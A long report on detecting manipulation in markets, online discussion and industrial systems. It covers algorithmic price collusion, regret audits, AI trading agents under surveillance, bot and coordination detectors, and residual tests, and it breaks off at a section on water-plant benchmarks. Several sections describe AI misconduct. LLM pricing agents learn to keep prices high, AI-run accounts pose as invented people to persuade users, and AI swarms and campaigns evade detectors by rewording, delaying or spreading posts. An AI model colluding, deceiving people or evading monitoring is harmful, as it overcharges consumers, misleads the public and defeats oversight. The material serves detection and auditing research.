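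### Are the unconfirmed alerts undetected manipulation?

Chen and Hybinette suggest that some of the 31 unconfirmed alerts in India may be real manipulation that SEBI did not list. SEBI reviewed the 30 most profitable days in detail, so it could easily have missed manipulation on less profitable days. If all 31 alerts were real, precision would be 100 percent instead of 24 percent.

Chen and Hybinette's main evidence is that the three inputs contributed to alerts in almost the same proportions on unconfirmed days as on listed days. The average cosine similarity was 0.99, where 1 means identical proportions. But high similarity is easy to get with only three inputs that can only contribute positive amounts. Across all alerts, the average shares were 40.5 percent for option price, 39 percent for implied volatility and 20.5 percent for Delta-velocity. A day on which each input contributed a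 third would still have a similarity of 0.96 to that average. All the days compared had also triggered the same detector, so some resemblance was to be expected. Chen and Hybinette acknowledge that the shared proportions might describe extreme days in general.

They also matched the ten listed days with ten unlisted days of similar volatility and found that Delta-velocity still differed. But they drew the matches from days that had not triggered an alert, and Delta-velocity is one of the detector's inputs, so some difference was likely whether or not the unconfirmed alerts were manipulation.

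The two highest-scoring unconfirmed alerts fell on June 4 and 5, 2024, when India was reacting to its general election results. The results are an obvious innocent explanation for violent price movements, though a manipulator might also choose such days as cover. The three inputs do not distinguish between these explanations. None of the seven models raised precision above 27 percent, which would be expected if the inputs lacked the necessary information or if SEBI's list were incomplete.

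The days that SEBI reviewed in detail but left off its list would make a more reliable innocent group than days nobody examined. SEBI's order also temporarily barred Jane Street from the Indian market in July 2025, which provides a natural experiment. If the firm caused many of the unconfirmed alerts, those alerts should have been less frequent after the order than on earlier days of similar volatility. Trading records that identify the participants would allow a more direct test, because they could show whether one firm was pushing the index on the flagged days.

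## Auditing prices set by learning algorithms

In the Nasdaq and spoofing cases, investigators found people who had meant to distort prices. A seller that lets learning software set its prices can have a similar effect without meaning to. The software is an optimizer with a known goal, profit, but the seller may not know how it pursues that goal. When competing sellers all use such software, the programs can learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the sellers. Investigators will find no incriminating phone calls and no programmer who can explain the plan, so they have to rely mainly on records of prices and sales.

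### How software learns to keep prices up

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated markets in which every seller used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table of estimates. Each entry, Q(s, a), is the total profit it expects from charging price a after the recent prices s. Once it sees the result, it corrects that entry:

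new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ profit + δ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here α sets how fast the program learns, δ is the weight on the next period's profit relative to this period's, and s′ is the situation its price leads to. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry, but sometimes tries one at random.

The term with δ explains how a program can learn not to cut its price. In the standard version of this market, two sellers each have a production cost of 1. We can calculate their profits from the demand formula, scaled to 100 potential customers per period:

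| Prices | Profit per seller, per period |
|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47, the competitive price | 22 |
| Both charge 1.92, the price a monopolist would choose | 34 |
| One cuts to 1.66, the other stays at 1.92 | 41 for the one that cuts |

With a discount factor δ of 0.95, charging 1.92 forever earns a seller a discounted profit of about 675. If the seller cuts its price for one period and its rival does not respond, the total rises to 682. If the rival responds with one period of competitive prices before both return to 1.92, the total falls to 672. A program that has encountered this retaliation can learn that price cuts are unprofitable.

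Calvano and colleagues found that the programs typically settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. A price cut set off a limited period of punishment, followed by a gradual return to the earlier prices. The effect weakened as the number of sellers grew, but was still substantial with three or four. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to finish learning, although prices began to rise much earlier.

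High prices alone do not show that programs have learned to collude. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier simulation in which programs with no memory of past actions restricted output even more than programs with memory. A program without memory can't punish a rival, so these programs had probably failed to find a good strategy. Critics have raised a similar doubt about Calvano's results. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, cite one group that considers the evidence for systematic collusion insufficient and another that showed how poor exploration can produce prices that only look collusive. Customers pay too much in either case, but a search for retaliation would miss prices that are high by mistake.

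### Language models and trading programs

Language models don't need the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in the same kind of market for 300 periods. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and their instructions told them to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The researchers compared two versions of the instructions. Prices ended above the competitive level under both, but they were much higher under the version that ended by repeating that the agent should not undermine profitability than under the one that pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Outsiders do not normally see such instructions. Fish and colleagues later found the same pattern with the newer GPT-5.2.

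To find out why the agents avoided price cuts, the researchers rewound finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged 0.039 more on average, about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. Only someone who controls the agents can run this test, but a second test needs only prices. It predicts each agent's price from its own previous price and its rival's. Under the instructions that led to higher prices, a rival's cut of 0.10 predicted a cut of about 0.01 in the next period, and roughly half of that remained one period later. Under the other instructions, the predicted cut was only 0.002.

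A price cut that follows a rival's cut is consistent with punishment. In a real market, where costs change, the same pattern would also appear if two shops passed on the same saving a day apart.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices were above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs with the first instructions and 29 percent with the second. The two agents' prices were generally lower than in the original experiment but seemed to follow each other more closely, so prices that move together are poor evidence that prices are too high. When Garra deducted simulated damages that grew with the overcharge, prices came close to the competitive level, as one would expect from an optimizer whose earlier way of making a profit no longer worked.

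Trading programs can similarly learn to trade less aggressively. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which well-informed speculators used learning programs. The programs under-reacted to their information and so earned more than they would have in competition, while prices became less informative. In some markets the threat of punishment sustained this behaviour. It also arose when the programs shared the same learning biases, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity", even in efficient markets, where punishment did not work. An investigator would then find no retaliation and might mistake many separate programs with the same flaw for a single controller.

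### Evidence from German petrol stations

Software for setting petrol prices became widely available in Germany in 2017, but no public record showed which stations had adopted it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred which stations had done so from detailed price records. They looked for structural breaks, dates at which a station's pricing behaviour changed abruptly and did not change back. For example, a station that suddenly starts changing its price much more often may have switched from a manager to a program. Most of the breaks fell around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method.

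Simply comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a station might buy software when its local market is already changing. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations. A decision made for a whole brand is less likely to depend on conditions around any one station.

Assad and colleagues found that adopting the pricing software raised margins, the gap between the price of fuel and its cost, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. This pattern is a better signature than high prices alone, because if the software were simply better at predicting what drivers would pay, margins should also have risen at monopoly stations and at stations that adopted alone.

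The design's weakest point is that the researchers never observed adoption directly. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 percent of the stations labelled as adopters had not adopted. If the errors were independent, only 64 percent of the pairs labelled as two adopters would actually be two adopters. Random errors like these would usually make the effect look smaller than it is, but other errors could create a false effect. For instance, two stations might start watching each other closely after a change of management, which could produce a break at both and raise both margins without any software.

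The headquarters method also assumes that brands made no other changes when they introduced the software. If a brand also adopted a policy of not starting price wars, the estimated effect of the software would include the effect of the policy. Monopoly stations would not reveal the problem, because such a policy makes no difference where there is no rival.

Even if the software raised margins, the study does not show how. Clark and Ershov, two of its authors, conclude in a summary that adoption "may have softened competition". Learned retaliation could have done this, but so could a shared bias or a cautious rule that the vendor built in.

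### The regret audit

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose auditing each seller separately. The audit estimates the seller's regret, which is how much more the seller would have earned by charging different prices while everyone else behaved as they did.

Suppose a shop charges 10 for something that costs it 4, and sells 50 a day. It earns 6 × 50 = 300. At a price of 8 it would have sold 90 and earned 4 × 90 = 360, so its regret, the profit it forgoes, is 60 a day. This could easily be a mistake on a single day. But software built to increase profit should eventually find the better price, and a seller that forgoes 60 a day for months is responding to something other than each day's demand, perhaps the risk of a price war.

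The same calculation applies to the simulated market described earlier. A seller that charges 1.92 earns 34 but could earn 41 by cutting its price to 1.66. The threat of retaliation makes the high price worthwhile in the long run, but the audit compares profits within each period, so it records a regret of about 7.

Comparing the seller's earnings with those from one fixed price is not enough, because a seller can hide high prices on some days behind good decisions on others. Suppose the shop has both quiet and busy days, with these daily profits:

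| | At a price of 6 | At a price of 8 | At a price of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 120 | 40 | 0 |
| Busy day | 220 | 360 | 300 |

The shop charges 6 on quiet days and 10 on busy ones, so it earns 420 over one day of each kind. No single price would do better, since the best of them, 8, earns 400. But if the shop charged 8 whenever it now charges 10, it would earn 480. Hartline and colleagues therefore use calibrated regret, which looks for the best replacement for each price separately:

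regret = Σ_p max_q (1/T) Σ_t π_t(p) · [ (q − c) · x_t(q) − (p − c) · x_t(p) ]

Here p is a price the seller used, q is a possible replacement, c is the cost, T is the number of periods, and x_t(q) is the amount the seller would have sold at price q in period t. The software chose p in period t with probability π_t(p). If quiet and busy days are equally common, the shop's calibrated regret is 30 a day. Two sellers cannot both bring their calibrated regret to zero while keeping prices above the competitive range.

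The audit works as follows:

1. The seller logs every price it charged, the quantity it sold, and the probability that its software gave to each possible price. The auditor does not need the rivals' prices or the software's code.
2. The auditor estimates what the seller would have sold at other prices from the occasions when the software tried them. Rare trials get more weight. If the software charges 8 on 5 percent of days, each of those days counts 20 times.
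3. The auditor calculates the regret for every cost that the seller might plausibly have, and keeps the lowest result.
4. The auditor adds a margin for error, which is larger if the software rarely experiments. If the total is above a set limit, the seller fails.

The original audit required the seller's software to try every possible price now and then. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removed this requirement by making a pessimistic assumption about untried prices. The auditor assumes that the seller would have sold as much at an untried price as at the next lower price it tried. If it tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that every customer would have bought.

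### Who fails the audit, and who slips through

Under this assumption, a shop that always charges the same price can fail the audit even if that price was its best one. Suppose a shop always charges 10, has 200 visitors a day, and earns 300 a day. Its records don't rule out the possibility that all 200 would have bought at 9, which would have earned it 1,000, so the auditor has to allow for that possibility and fail the shop.

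Sellers that set prices badly also fail the audit. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good pricing algorithms are readily available, and they think a seller has little business reason to use a poor one. That seems reasonable for a large online retailer but less so for a corner shop. A seller whose costs keep changing may also fail, since the audit assumes a fixed cost. A seller that keeps its price high to protect a luxury brand may fail too, because the benefit comes later and does not appear in today's sales.

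The audit also needs a lot of data. Suppose a seller has ten possible prices, its software charges each one at least 5 percent of the time, and the regret limit is 5 percent of the highest price. For 95 percent confidence, the audit needs about 290 million rounds of pricing, according to the formula that Hartline and colleagues prove. This is a worst-case guarantee, and an audit of ordinary data might need far fewer rounds, but the researchers recommend the method mainly for online markets with very frequent sales.

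Some sellers with high prices would still pass, because the auditor may not know their costs. In the shop example, a cost of 5.50 instead of 4 would make the two prices equally profitable, at 225 each, and the regret of 60 would disappear. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with two Q-learning programs. The highest competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55, but the programs mostly settled on 0.60 and 0.65. At the first seller's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012, twice an example limit of 0.006. If the auditor thought the cost might be as high as 0.3, its estimated regret fell to about 0.003 and the seller passed. The programs had the correct costs and were not trying to deceive anyone. An auditor therefore needs independent evidence of costs, such as supplier invoices.

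Failing the audit would not currently be illegal in the United States, where courts generally require evidence of an agreement between sellers. Hartline and colleagues propose a new rule requiring sellers who use pricing algorithms to pass the audit.

### AI trading agents under surveillance

Market surveillance usually looks for particular patterns of orders rather than forgone profit. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested how such surveillance treats AI agents with legitimate tasks. The study ran 1,680 simulated twelve-minute trading sessions with two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In each session, the agent either bought a fixed quantity or acted as a market maker, as the Nasdaq dealers did.

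The fixed rules triggered alerts in only 15 sessions, all for self-matches, in which a market-making agent traded with itself by placing an order that matched one of its own earlier orders. Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions without any controls, and in 2 of 30 when its instructions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Haiku did it in 3 of 240. People sometimes trade with themselves to make a market look busier than it is, but a trader that updates its prices without cancelling an old order leaves the same record, so the alerts are weak evidence of what the agents were trying to do.

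Nandi and colleagues also tested controls that check each order before it reaches the market. Alerts fell to zero only because the controls rejected any order that would have matched one of the agent's own orders. A regulator who saw only completed trades might conclude that the agent had learned to behave better. The controls also reduced the amount that Sonnet both bought and sold by about 15 percent, mostly through other restrictions, such as a limit on how many prices it could have orders waiting at.

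Sonnet refused in all 240 rounds to design trading schedules that the fixed rules would miss, but an automated search found some. The researchers ran 2,400 sessions with these schedules and compared the fixed rules with two other detectors. One used the ratio of orders and cancellations to completed trades, and the other was a statistical model trained on examples to combine seven features of a session. The table shows how many sessions each detector flagged.

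| Detector | Schedules from the search | Large legitimate market maker | Other legitimate traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0 of 2,400 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| Ratio of orders to trades | 1,816 of 2,400 | 22 of 100 | 1 of 400 |
| Learned model | 2,400 of 2,400 | 15 of 100 | 0 of 400 |

The learned model detected every case of manipulation, but it had trained on schedules of the same general type, so it may miss other kinds. All its false alarms involved the large market maker, which often replaces its orders. If 1 percent of such a trader's sessions were manipulative, and a detector flagged all of those and 15 percent of the rest, only about 6 percent of the flagged sessions would be manipulative.

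These experiments also tested only one account at a time, so they could not show whether several agents would learn to keep prices high together. Detecting that may require records from many firms. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes that regulators run their own AI agents to search anonymized data from across the financial industry for signs of collusion.

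## Finding coordinated accounts in online discussion

Manipulation on social media can also be spread over many accounts. Researchers tried for years to judge accounts one at a time before comparing them with one another.

### Scoring single accounts

Early work mostly looked for social bots, accounts that pretend to be people but run automatically to influence opinion. The most popular detector was Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University built for Twitter (now X). They trained it on accounts already labelled as human or bot. It used more than 1,000 features, such as how often an account posted, to score each account from 0 to 1. Many studies picked a threshold, often 0.5, and counted every account above it as a bot.

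*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) reports that the bot detector Botometer misclassified many accounts known to belong to real people. In April 2018 it classified 47 percent of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. By May 2019 that figure had fallen to 0.4 percent, possibly because the developers had added those accounts to the training data as examples of humans. That month Botometer still flagged 12 percent of Nobel laureates, 18 percent of Reuters journalists and 36 percent of the staff of the German news agency dpa as bots. It also missed 61 percent of the bots in a public collection.

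A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, collected daily scores for 4,134 accounts over three months. At a threshold of 0.76, and assuming 15 percent of Twitter accounts were bots, precision was 59 percent and recall was 20 percent. These figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 2.5 percent and a likelihood ratio of about 8. If only 1 percent of accounts were bots, about one flagged account in 13 would be a bot. The scores were also unstable, with more than a quarter of the openly labelled bots they had collected scoring above the threshold on some days and below it on others.

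One study estimated that 9.9 percent of the followers of German political parties were bots in 2017. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the count in May 2019 with the same threshold for flagging an account as a bot and got 51.8 percent. A threshold of 0.5 would have given 67 percent. They argue that such counts are circular, because choosing a threshold amounts to assuming a base rate, which is what the study is supposed to measure. They also inspected hundreds of flagged accounts by hand and did not find a single social bot. A good enough bot could pass such an inspection, but the result is strong evidence that most of the flagged accounts belonged to ordinary people.

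*Botometer 101* (2022) replies that any tool trained on labelled examples will make some mistakes, and it accuses critics of cherry-picking. It reports an AUC of 0.99 on the developers' own data. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had found an AUC of 0.85 for an earlier version on the accounts they studied. A tool usually does best on data like its training data.

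The developers had also suggested that some of the flagged German politicians might partly automate their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 and found only one who did, by automatically copying Facebook posts to Twitter. The developers' point about how people used the scores is stronger, because their website had advised against treating every account above an arbitrary threshold as a bot.

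Even a perfect bot detector would not show whether someone was steering a discussion. It would flag an automated account that posts earthquake alerts, although that account has no hidden goal, and it would miss a paid worker with 20 false identities because the worker is human.

### Connecting accounts that behave alike

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, look for groups of accounts that are more alike than independent users should be. One account changing its name is normal, for example, but several accounts taking turns with the same names is suspicious. The method works as follows:

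1. Choose a trace that the suspected campaign would leave, such as shared links, similar images or the times of posts.
2. Connect each account to its traces, and drop accounts that have left too few.
3. Give rare traces more weight, because many unconnected people share a popular link.
4. Compute the similarity between each pair of accounts.
5. Keep only the strongest ties, such as the top 0.5 or 1 percent.
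6. Read off the groups. Two accounts are in the same group if a tie connects them directly or through other accounts.

For links, the weights and similarities can be calculated like this:

w = ln(N / n)

similarity of A and B = Σ w² over links both shared / √( Σ w² over A's links × Σ w² over B's links )

Here N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the link. With 100,000 accounts, a link that 10,000 of them shared has a weight of 2.3, and a link that 20 shared has a weight of 8.5. If two accounts each shared ten links of each kind and have five links in common, their similarity is 0.03 when all five are popular and 0.47 when all five are rare. Without the weights, it would be 0.25 in both cases.

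Pacheco and colleagues applied the method to five Twitter datasets. Among 2,945 accounts that posted images about protests in Hong Kong, they found three groups, totaling 315 accounts, that had shared the same pictures. One group supported the protests and two opposed them. In tweets about cryptocurrencies, they found accounts that promoted the same coins during the same half-hour periods.

Bot scores could be checked in three of the five cases. In two of those three, most of the coordinated accounts had low scores, typical of humans, so a search for bots would have missed most of them.

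### How many ties arise by luck

Suppose 100,000 unconnected accounts choose from 10,000 equally popular links, and each account shares about 20 of them. Two accounts should then have 0.04 links in common on average. The chance that a given pair has five or more in common is only about 8 in 10 billion, but 100,000 accounts form 5 billion pairs, so about four pairs will have that many in common by luck, without any coordination.

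Some real links are more popular than others. If 100 of the links attract half of all the shares, two accounts have about one link in common on average, and about 18 million pairs have five or more in common.

Weighting rare links more heavily helps with this problem, but it doesn't help when accounts share the same links because they belong to a real community. Suppose the accounts belong to 50 communities of 2,000 people, such as fans of different football clubs, and each community shares only its own 200 links. Every link is as popular overall as in the first example, so the weights make no difference.

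| How accounts choose links | Average links in common | Pairs with five or more in common |
|---|---|---|
| All links equally popular | 0.04 | about 4 |
| 100 popular links get half of the shares | 1.0 | about 18 million |
| 50 communities with separate links | 2.0 within a community | about 5 million |

Keeping a fixed percentage of ties does not solve this, because some ties are always in the top 0.5 percent. In the first example, about 196 million pairs share at least one link, so the method would keep nearly a million ties even though nobody is coordinating. Pacheco and colleagues recommend inspecting the groups by hand. They also suggest shuffling the connections between accounts and traces many times to see which similarities chance can explain. A shuffle that preserves each link's popularity would account for the 18 million pairs in the second row of the table. But it would also break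 up the communities, so the 5 million pairs in the third row would still look suspicious.

*A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) discusses methods that narrow the search by connecting accounts only if they repeatedly share the same thing within a short period, such as ten seconds. If two people each share a link at a random time during the same week, there is about a 1 in 2,500 chance that they do so within two minutes of each other. But people often share news as soon as it appears. In the 2025 Telegram data described below, about one in ten forwarded messages was forwarded within roughly two minutes of the original post, so two unconnected channels that forward the same post would both do so that quickly about 1 time in 100.

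Accounts that discuss the same subject but have no known connection to a campaign make a better baseline. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a public collection of state-backed campaigns that a platform had removed, along with the collection's control accounts, which used the same hashtags at around the same time. However, testing a method on known campaigns can only show how well it finds operations like those the platform had already caught.

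Even real coordination may be harmless. The largest group that Pacheco and colleagues found in one day of tweets before the 2018 US elections consisted of 404 accounts that had all posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president on its users' behalf after gun deaths. The app generated the messages, but the account holders may have been sincere supporters of gun control who had chosen to use it.

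Di Marco and colleagues distinguish coordinated behaviour, which is unusual similarity, from coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which relies on fake accounts. In *Beyond Disinformation*, Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026) point out that investigators usually can't verify intent directly, and recommend combining evidence about what the accounts post, whether they are what they seem, whether they act together and whether they disclose it.

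### The fox8 botnet

Language models can give every account in a campaign its own wording, which removes some of the traces that these methods use. The first AI-run networks were still easy to expose when their operators didn't check what the accounts posted. Some automated accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal, which includes the phrase "as an AI language model".

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for that phrase and found 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100, about 76 were probably people quoting ChatGPT, but some of the others kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, including fox8.news. Yang and Menczer searched for those links and found 1,140 accounts, which they named the fox8 botnet. The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency, and many used stolen selfies.

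The shared links cannot confirm that the accounts belonged together, because Yang and Menczer had used those links to select them. The accounts' other connections are better evidence. On average, each account followed about 13 others in the group, with much less variation than among ordinary users. Pairs of fox8 accounts were also about 12 times as likely to have replied to each other as pairs in a comparison group of accounts that had posted the same phrase.

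Botometer's recall on the fox8 accounts was close to zero. Yang and Menczer then tried OpenAI's detector of AI-written text, averaging its scores over each account's tweets. This separated the fox8 accounts fairly well from human accounts recorded years earlier. But at the same threshold, the detector flagged 815 of 1,986 random accounts (41 percent). They inspected the 250 accounts with the highest scores, and only a few looked suspicious. The detector was unreliable on short texts, scoring even "thank you" and "amen" above the threshold.

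An operator can prevent this kind of exposure by filtering out refusals before posting. The fox8 case therefore shows that such networks existed by 2023, but gives little idea of how many there were.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A later operation became known because the people running it disclosed it. To test whether AI could change people's views, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* dates the experiment from November 2024 to March 2025 and notes that the researchers reviewed the comments before posting them. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts made more than a thousand comments and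 took on invented identities, including a trauma counsellor and a survivor of sexual assault.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers, who notified them in what Ho (2025) describes as "part of a disclosure step" in the study. According to 404 Media, Reddit's automatic filters had eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users without telling the accounts' owner. But the moderators had not known that the accounts belonged to a single operation.

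A search for coordination might also have missed these accounts. On average, each account posted only once every few days, and each comment argued against whatever opinion someone else had posted. The accounts could pursue their common goal without sharing links, a message or a schedule.

### AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect future operations to combine this variety with much larger scale. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions. The agents need little human oversight and can work on several platforms.

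A swarm could avoid suspicious similarity by giving each account its own slang and posting times, or by copying the statistical patterns of a real grassroots movement. Schroeder and colleagues therefore see detection as a way to make manipulation harder, not to prevent it entirely. They present the harms as possible, depending on how platforms and governments respond.

A swarm's ability to adapt might also help expose it. A change in how a platform ranks posts would provide a natural experiment, because accounts under one controller might all change tactics within hours. Honest publishers also respond to such changes, so the analyst would need to know how quickly they normally respond.

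Accounts can look coordinated without a detailed joint plan. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi et al., 2025) simulated a small social network in which ten AI agents promoted a political candidate and 40 played ordinary users. In one version, the ten knew only their goal. In a second, they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third, they regularly discussed and voted on strategy. Knowing their teammates produced almost as much coordination as the discussions did. A tightly connected group of accounts is therefore weak evidence that someone is instructing each one.

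### Testing detectors on campaigns with known members

On a real platform, researchers rarely know which accounts belong to a campaign, so they cannot tell how many a detector has missed. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this problem by adding artificial campaigns to a copy of real data. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran from March to August 2025.

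Each artificial campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. Every day, a language model wrote ten ordinary posts for each channel as cover, and each channel also published one or four posts that promoted an invented story. The researchers tested 20 kinds of campaign, with three versions of each. They varied whether the channels copied, reworded or translated the story, and whether they posted together or hours apart. The table gives the AUC for telling campaign channels from real ones.

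| What the detector compares | A campaign it finds easily | A campaign that avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts: 1.00 | Reworded posts: 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | Posts with the same link: 1.00 | Posts without links: uninformative |
| Time of posting | Within five minutes: 0.95–0.97 | Spread over six hours: 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | Reworded stories with distinctive names: 0.86–0.93 | Vague rumours: 0.74–0.80 |
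| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day: 1.00 | One vague post a day: 0.87–0.94 |

An operator with a language model can reword posts, delay them and remove links with almost no effort. Only the detector that compared the meaning of posts handled all three changes. It also worked when half of a campaign's channels posted in English and half in Russian.

The AUC makes the results for quiet campaigns look better than they are. In the hardest case, each channel expressed a vague rumour in its own style once a day. The AUC was 0.87, but on average only 3 percent of the ten highest-scoring channels belonged to the campaign. To find 80 percent of the campaign's channels, the detector had to flag 16.6 percent of the real ones. With ten campaign channels among 195 real ones, that is about 8 correct alarms and 32 false ones.

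The false alarms were also uneven across groups. At that setting, the detector flagged 29 percent of the channels that collect publicly available intelligence and 27 percent of those aligned with Iran, but only 2 percent of Palestinian and other Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. These rates are rough because some groups are small, with only eight Israeli channels. Channels that relay the same news agencies publish similar posts, so a detector sensitive enough to find quiet campaigns may flag some political communities much more often than others.

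### When ordinary posts also come from AI

Antonakaki and Ioannidis then tried the campaigns in a simulated version of Telegram. A language model played 100 of the channels, using each real channel's description, sample posts and usual level of activity. The simulation replayed real posts from 20 state-affiliated channels as its source of news. Nobody told the simulated channels that a war had begun in June 2025, but their daily output about the conflict had a correlation of 0.86 with the real output, compared with 0.64 for a simple statistical model. But on the first day of the war, their posts about the conflict rose to only 2.2 times the previous week's median, compared with 10.6 times in reality.

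Every detector failed in this simulation. The detector that compared meaning had an AUC of only about 0.6, even for a kind of campaign it had found perfectly in the real data. Campaign channels published more cover posts here, which made them harder to find, but the detectors failed mainly because the ordinary channels were too alike. Their median similarity score was 6.1, compared with 0.14 for the real channels, because one model had written all their posts in response to the same news.

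Schroeder and colleagues recommend testing detectors in simulations, but these results suggest that a simulation can badly misstate how well a detector works unless the simulated ordinary users are as varied as real ones. Real platforms could also become harder to monitor as more people write with the help of a few popular models.

The detector also made errors when a campaign persuaded ordinary channels, because similarity alone cannot distinguish a campaign's members from the people it has persuaded. When some ordinary channels could see a campaign's posts, between 10 and 15 of them began to repeat its story in their own words, and the detector flagged many of these channels. None repeated the story when no ordinary channel could see the posts.

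### Estimating how much text AI writes

It is easier to estimate the share of AI-written text in a large collection than to judge a single short post. Language models use some words much more often than people do. Analysts can use the years before ChatGPT to predict how many texts would now contain those words, and then measure the excess. If AI text and human text use the words at different rates, then

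p = s × a + (1 − s) × q

which gives

s = (p − q) / (a − q)

Here s is the share of texts written with AI, p is the share of all texts that contain at least one of the chosen words, q is the value of p predicted from the earlier years, and a is the share of texts known to come from AI that contain at least one of the words. Suppose q is 4 percent, p is 10 percent and a, measured on sample AI comments, is 34 percent (invented figures). The estimate of s is then (10 − 4)/(34 − 4), or 20 percent. An analyst who doesn't know a can set it to 100 percent, its highest possible value, which gives a minimum for s of (10 − 4)/(100 − 4), or about 6 percent.

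The estimate will be too high if people have picked up the words from AI or if the discussion topics have changed. It may be too low if newer models tend to use different words.

These estimates do not show whether anyone is steering the discussion. If 20 percent of a forum's comments come from AI, thousands of unconnected people may be using it to translate or correct their writing. A secret campaign with 1,000 comments among a million would raise the share by only 0.1 percentage points. If the excess words were concentrated among accounts that promoted one opinion, those accounts would deserve a closer look, but they might belong to people writing in a second language.

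### Access to platform data in 2026

Much of the evidence on coordination comes from Twitter data that researchers could once collect for free. Yang and Menczer warned in 2023 that Twitter's suspension of this access might make it impossible to repeat their study or find new botnets. Older collections are still available, including the removed campaigns and control accounts that Di Marco and colleagues used, but they provide little evidence about operations that use current AI models.

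Telegram is more open, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected their messages through its official interface, which provided each post's text, time, and view and reaction counts, along with the original source of forwarded messages. They read the view counts in September 2026, more than a year after the posts were published, so the counts do not show how many people saw each post at the time. But Telegram does not publish data on accounts it has removed, so researchers have no official list of known campaigns there.

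In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can also request non-public data if they need it to study risks to society in the EU. The non-public data could in principle include records that link accounts more directly than their posts do, such as shared devices or login addresses. Researchers have to apply for specific data for each project, so this route is better suited to investigating a suspected campaign than to searching continuously for unknown ones.

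## Checking physical systems for interference

Operators of power grids, water plants and factories have a better baseline than analysts of markets or social media, because physical laws limit what their sensors can show. Water that flows into a tank must either raise the level or flow out. An operator can use a model of the plant to predict each sensor reading, then check the residual, the difference between the reading and the prediction, for signs of interference.

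### The residual test

The simplest test compares the square of the residual with its usual variance:

g = (y − ŷ)² / σ²

Here y is the reading, ŷ is the prediction, and σ is the standard deviation of the residual in normal operation. An alarm sounds if g exceeds a threshold. With several sensors, g becomes the squared Mahalanobis distance of the residuals, which also rises when the readings no longer move together in the usual way.

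Suppose a tank has a floor area of one square metre, so that each litre raises the level by 1 mm. The level is 500 mm, and over the next minute 3 litres flow in and 1 litre flows out. The model predicts 502 mm, but the sensor shows 505 mm. If σ is 1 mm, g is 9. A threshold of 7.9 would flag this reading, but it would also flag 0.5 percent of normal readings, or about seven a day at one reading a minute. Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025) chose the same rate for a test on an electric motor in *DynaMark*.

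Small, steady interference is harder to detect from single readings. If someone secretly draws off 1 litre a minute, the average residual is −1 mm, and only 3.5 percent of readings exceed the threshold. But if the errors are independent, the average of 20 such residuals is about 4.5 standard errors below zero, so operators also add up residuals over time, often with CUSUM.

### How benchmarks flatter detectors

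*A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) describes SWaT as probably the dataset that researchers use most to test such detectors. It comes from a small six-stage water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, and includes both normal operation and staged attacks. Researchers usually report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

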